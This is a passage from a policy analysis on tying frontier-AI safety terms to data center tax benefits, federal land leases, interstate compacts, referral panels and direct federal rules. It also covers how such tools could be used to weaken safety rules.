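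Community benefit agreements have been tied to a federal decision before. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* traces them partly to bank mergers. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, federal regulators consider how well a bank serves its local communities before approving a merger, so banks sign agreements with local groups to improve their chances. The groups have influence because the bank needs federal approval, but most data centers need no comparable approval.

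Warner's bill would take away a larger benefit, the first-year deduction for any property used in an AI data center. The bill defines an AI data center as one that has at least one graphics processor and devotes at least 20 percent of the facility to AI. A building with a gold or platinum certificate from a private green-building program would keep the deduction. Because the rule depends on what the building is used for, a landlord couldn't avoid it by arguing that somebody else develops the models. Congress could use the same structure for safety, replacing the green certificate with proof that an approved auditor had checked every frontier developer at the site. It would also need a repayment rule, because the company would claim the deduction in the first year and a developer might break the law years later.

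### The terms set for federal land in January 2025

The Biden administration had already drafted safety terms that Congress could attach to such a benefit. President Biden's January 14 order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites that companies could lease for frontier data centers. Bidders had to describe the AI training they planned to do there and how they would secure the site.

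Two of the lease terms dealt directly with AI models. Owners and operators would have to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations". The memorandum would cover models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", so it would include models trained elsewhere and run there. Companies would also have to follow security standards for the building, its equipment and its model files. The directors of the institute and NIST would choose those standards in consultation with the defense, energy and intelligence chiefs.

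The order allowed one company to own a center and another to run it, and the memorandum applied to either. A developer that only bought computing from the operator would not have to sign. If Saline had been a federal project under the order, Oracle would have promised evaluations of OpenAI's models and would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to keep the promise. The order also set no minimum score for models and no penalty for a bad result. The two departments were to require the terms only as far as they judged them consistent with national security or the public interest.

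The departments were supposed to choose winners by June 30, 2025. President Trump revoked the order on July 23, so no data center operated under these terms. The replacement, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), also offers federal land. It adds financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives, for projects that meet criteria such as investing at least $500 million or adding more than 100 megawatts of demand. It has no terms on evaluating models.

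### An interstate compact

States could agree to use the same clause. Each legislature would enact identical text requiring it in every abatement and sales tax exemption above a certain size. A small commission would notify member states whenever a developer paid a penalty under a frontier AI law. The Supreme Court has held that states need Congress's consent only for compacts that increase their power at the federal government's expense, and a sceptical administration would probably argue that this one does.

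Compacts against subsidies have failed because members give up the ability to outbid their neighbours. A compact on this clause would require members to give up much less, since they could still offer any subsidy they liked. The state exemption is also worth more than a local abatement, so the threat of losing it would be more effective.

A company could still build in a state that had not joined the compact. California, New York and Illinois would be natural founders because they have frontier AI laws to enforce, but the compact would have little effect without states like Texas, Georgia and Virginia, where companies claim some of the largest exemptions. A member might also overlook violations by a company it wanted to keep, so the compact could let another member's attorney general sue.

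### Referral for national review

Under a referral system, a local body would pause its decision on certain projects and send them to a panel of federal agencies. The triggers might be a frontier developer's use of the site, foreign ownership or a very large power contract. The panel would advise the local body or, if Congress gave it the authority, block the project or set conditions.

Any county can already ask a federal agency for advice. In Grand Forks, however, the Air Force's letter came more than a year after the city announced the corn mill, so the panel would need a deadline. CFIUS, which reviews foreign purchases, normally has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation. That would be too slow for a place like Box Elder County, where the building official would have had 21 days to respond.

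The panel could usefully judge the site's owners, neighbours and protection against theft. The security standards that the January 2025 order called for would have been a reasonable starting point. Because the panel could not judge models that did not yet exist, it would have to review each new model when it arrived, which would amount to regulating the developer.

A developer could avoid the trigger by applying for a small project and expanding it later. A project can also escape the trigger without any intent to evade it. The Saline project's stated value passed $10 billion only after the township had settled, so a trigger set at that level would have missed it. A threshold in megawatts, with a new review for each expansion, would work better.

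### Direct rules on developers

Congress could also leave local deals alone and regulate developers, as the FRONTIER Act would. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A developer could lose the right to release its product, but it might avoid this by keeping a model below the law's thresholds or developing it in a country with weaker rules.

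A federal law of this kind could make the county's clause unenforceable. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred the state from buying from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law. The Court held that the state was adding its own punishment to a federal system of enforcement. If a federal frontier law replaced SB 53, a county that suspended an abatement over a violation would be adding its own punishment in much the same way. The clause might survive because federal labor law displaces state law unusually broadly, but Congress could remove the doubt by expressly allowing local governments to attach such consequences.

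| Design | Law it needs | Who checks | What the developer could lose | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Federal law for companies, or state law for counties | Energy Department or CAISI | Daily fines | File under a subsidiary and name no AI customer |
| Standard clause | State permission to add terms | Whoever enforces the named law | A year's local abatement | Choose another county |
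| Withheld federal benefit | Act of Congress | Tax authorities and an approved auditor | A grant or the first-year deduction | Do without the benefit |
| Interstate compact | The same statute in each state | Members' attorneys general | State sales tax exemption | Build in a state outside the compact |
| Referral | None for advice, an act of Congress for a binding decision | Panel of federal agencies | The site, or months of time | Apply small and expand later |
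| Direct rules | Act of Congress | CAISI or a new federal office | The right to release a model | Stay below the thresholds or move abroad |

Some of the designs depend on one another. A county clause is useless without a frontier law and someone to enforce it. A federal order to suspend a model is easier to verify if a notice rule has already given the government a list of sites. A referral panel would duplicate much of a strong federal regulator's work, except on building security.

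### The case for acting at state level

A state avoids several of these legal problems because it can give orders to its counties and controls the sales tax exemption. When Illinois reopens its paused incentive program, it could require compliance with SB 315, its frontier AI law. The state's commerce department would only have to ask the attorney general whether the developer had paid a penalty.

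Pennsylvania could add a safety term to its GRID Standards, which companies must meet to get faster permits and other state support. According to *No Free Ride* (Schmidt, 2026), a project must pay the full cost of the transmission upgrades it needs, create at least 200 construction jobs and 50 new jobs after four years, and pay at least 125 percent of the statewide wage. The developer must also notify local governments and hold public meetings. None of the requirements that Schmidt describes concerns AI models, but the structure would suit one that did. A company that disliked the terms could still build under the ordinary rules.

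A state without its own frontier AI law could refer to California's SB 53. A statute that automatically adopted every later change to SB 53 might violate the state's constitution, because some state courts do not let legislatures hand lawmaking to another government. The legislature could instead adopt the current text and update it from time to time.

Suspending the sales tax exemption in the sixth year would be a weak penalty, because companies save most of the tax when they first fill a building with servers, and the suspension would affect only replacements. Michigan can recover all the tax saved if it revokes a certificate within ten years, but demanding about $2 billion from a site like Saline over one late report would be far out of proportion, and legislators who expected that result would reject the condition. Penalties that increased with the seriousness of the violation would be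 easier to defend.

### How the same tools could weaken safety rules

An administration that opposes AI regulation could use most of these tools for the opposite purpose. President Trump revoked the January 2025 order with one sentence, and his December 2025 order told agencies to look for ways to withhold grants from states with AI laws it called onerous. If Congress made a federal tax benefit depend on approved local terms, a later Congress could define approved terms to exclude any clause about AI models. Companies would then press counties to delete those clauses to keep the benefit.

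A notice rule carries a similar danger. A national list of local deals would help safety officials find sites, but it would also show the Justice Department's AI litigation task force which counties had adopted a safety clause. A referral panel could declare a project safe after a superficial review. Congress could then forbid counties to consider AI dangers at all, just as it already forbids them to consider radio emissions from phone masts that meet federal limits.

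In May 2025, the House passed a moratorium on state and local AI rules, which the Senate later removed. The Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* argues that the moratorium would also have prevented local limits on data centers. The group campaigns against Republicans, and a court might have read the bill more narrowly, since an ordinary zoning rule does not regulate AI. A clause in a local deal that named an AI law would have been easier to challenge.

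Congress could reduce the risk by making any federal terms a minimum that states and counties may exceed, although a later Congress could change that. State law gives more protection against a change of president, but federal law can preempt it.

A county has to make the same choice when it words its clause. If the clause refers to SB 53 "or a law that replaces it", a weak federal law that replaced SB 53 would automatically become the county's standard. The county could instead copy the current text of SB 53 into the contract, so that the developer's promise would stay the same if the law changed. But if Congress displaced SB 53, California would no longer investigate violations of the old text, and the county would have to prove them itself.
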